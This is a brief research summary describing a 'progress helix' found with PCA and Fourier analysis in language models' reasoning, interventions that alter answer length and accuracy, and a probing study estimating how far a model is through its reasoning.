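In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues report a curve that makes exactly one revolution while a model writes out its reasoning. Using PCA and Fourier analysis, they found it in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen models working on a recursive arithmetic task and school maths problems. The curve could be an artefact, because a slow drift during an answer would also have its strongest Fourier component at one cycle per answer, however long the answer was.

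Their interventions are more informative than the shape. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for the signal made the answers considerably longer. They could also control answer length by changing the speed of movement along the helix, and accuracy was highest at 0.85 times the normal speed. When they replaced the natural path with an artificial helix of constant speed, the reasoning broke down. They attribute this to the same directions also containing information about numbers. These directions evidently influence when a model stops, but a path that drifted without ever forming a loop could have the same effect.

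Models may represent their progress only roughly. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes predicted which tenth of its reasoning a model had reached with about 29% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.
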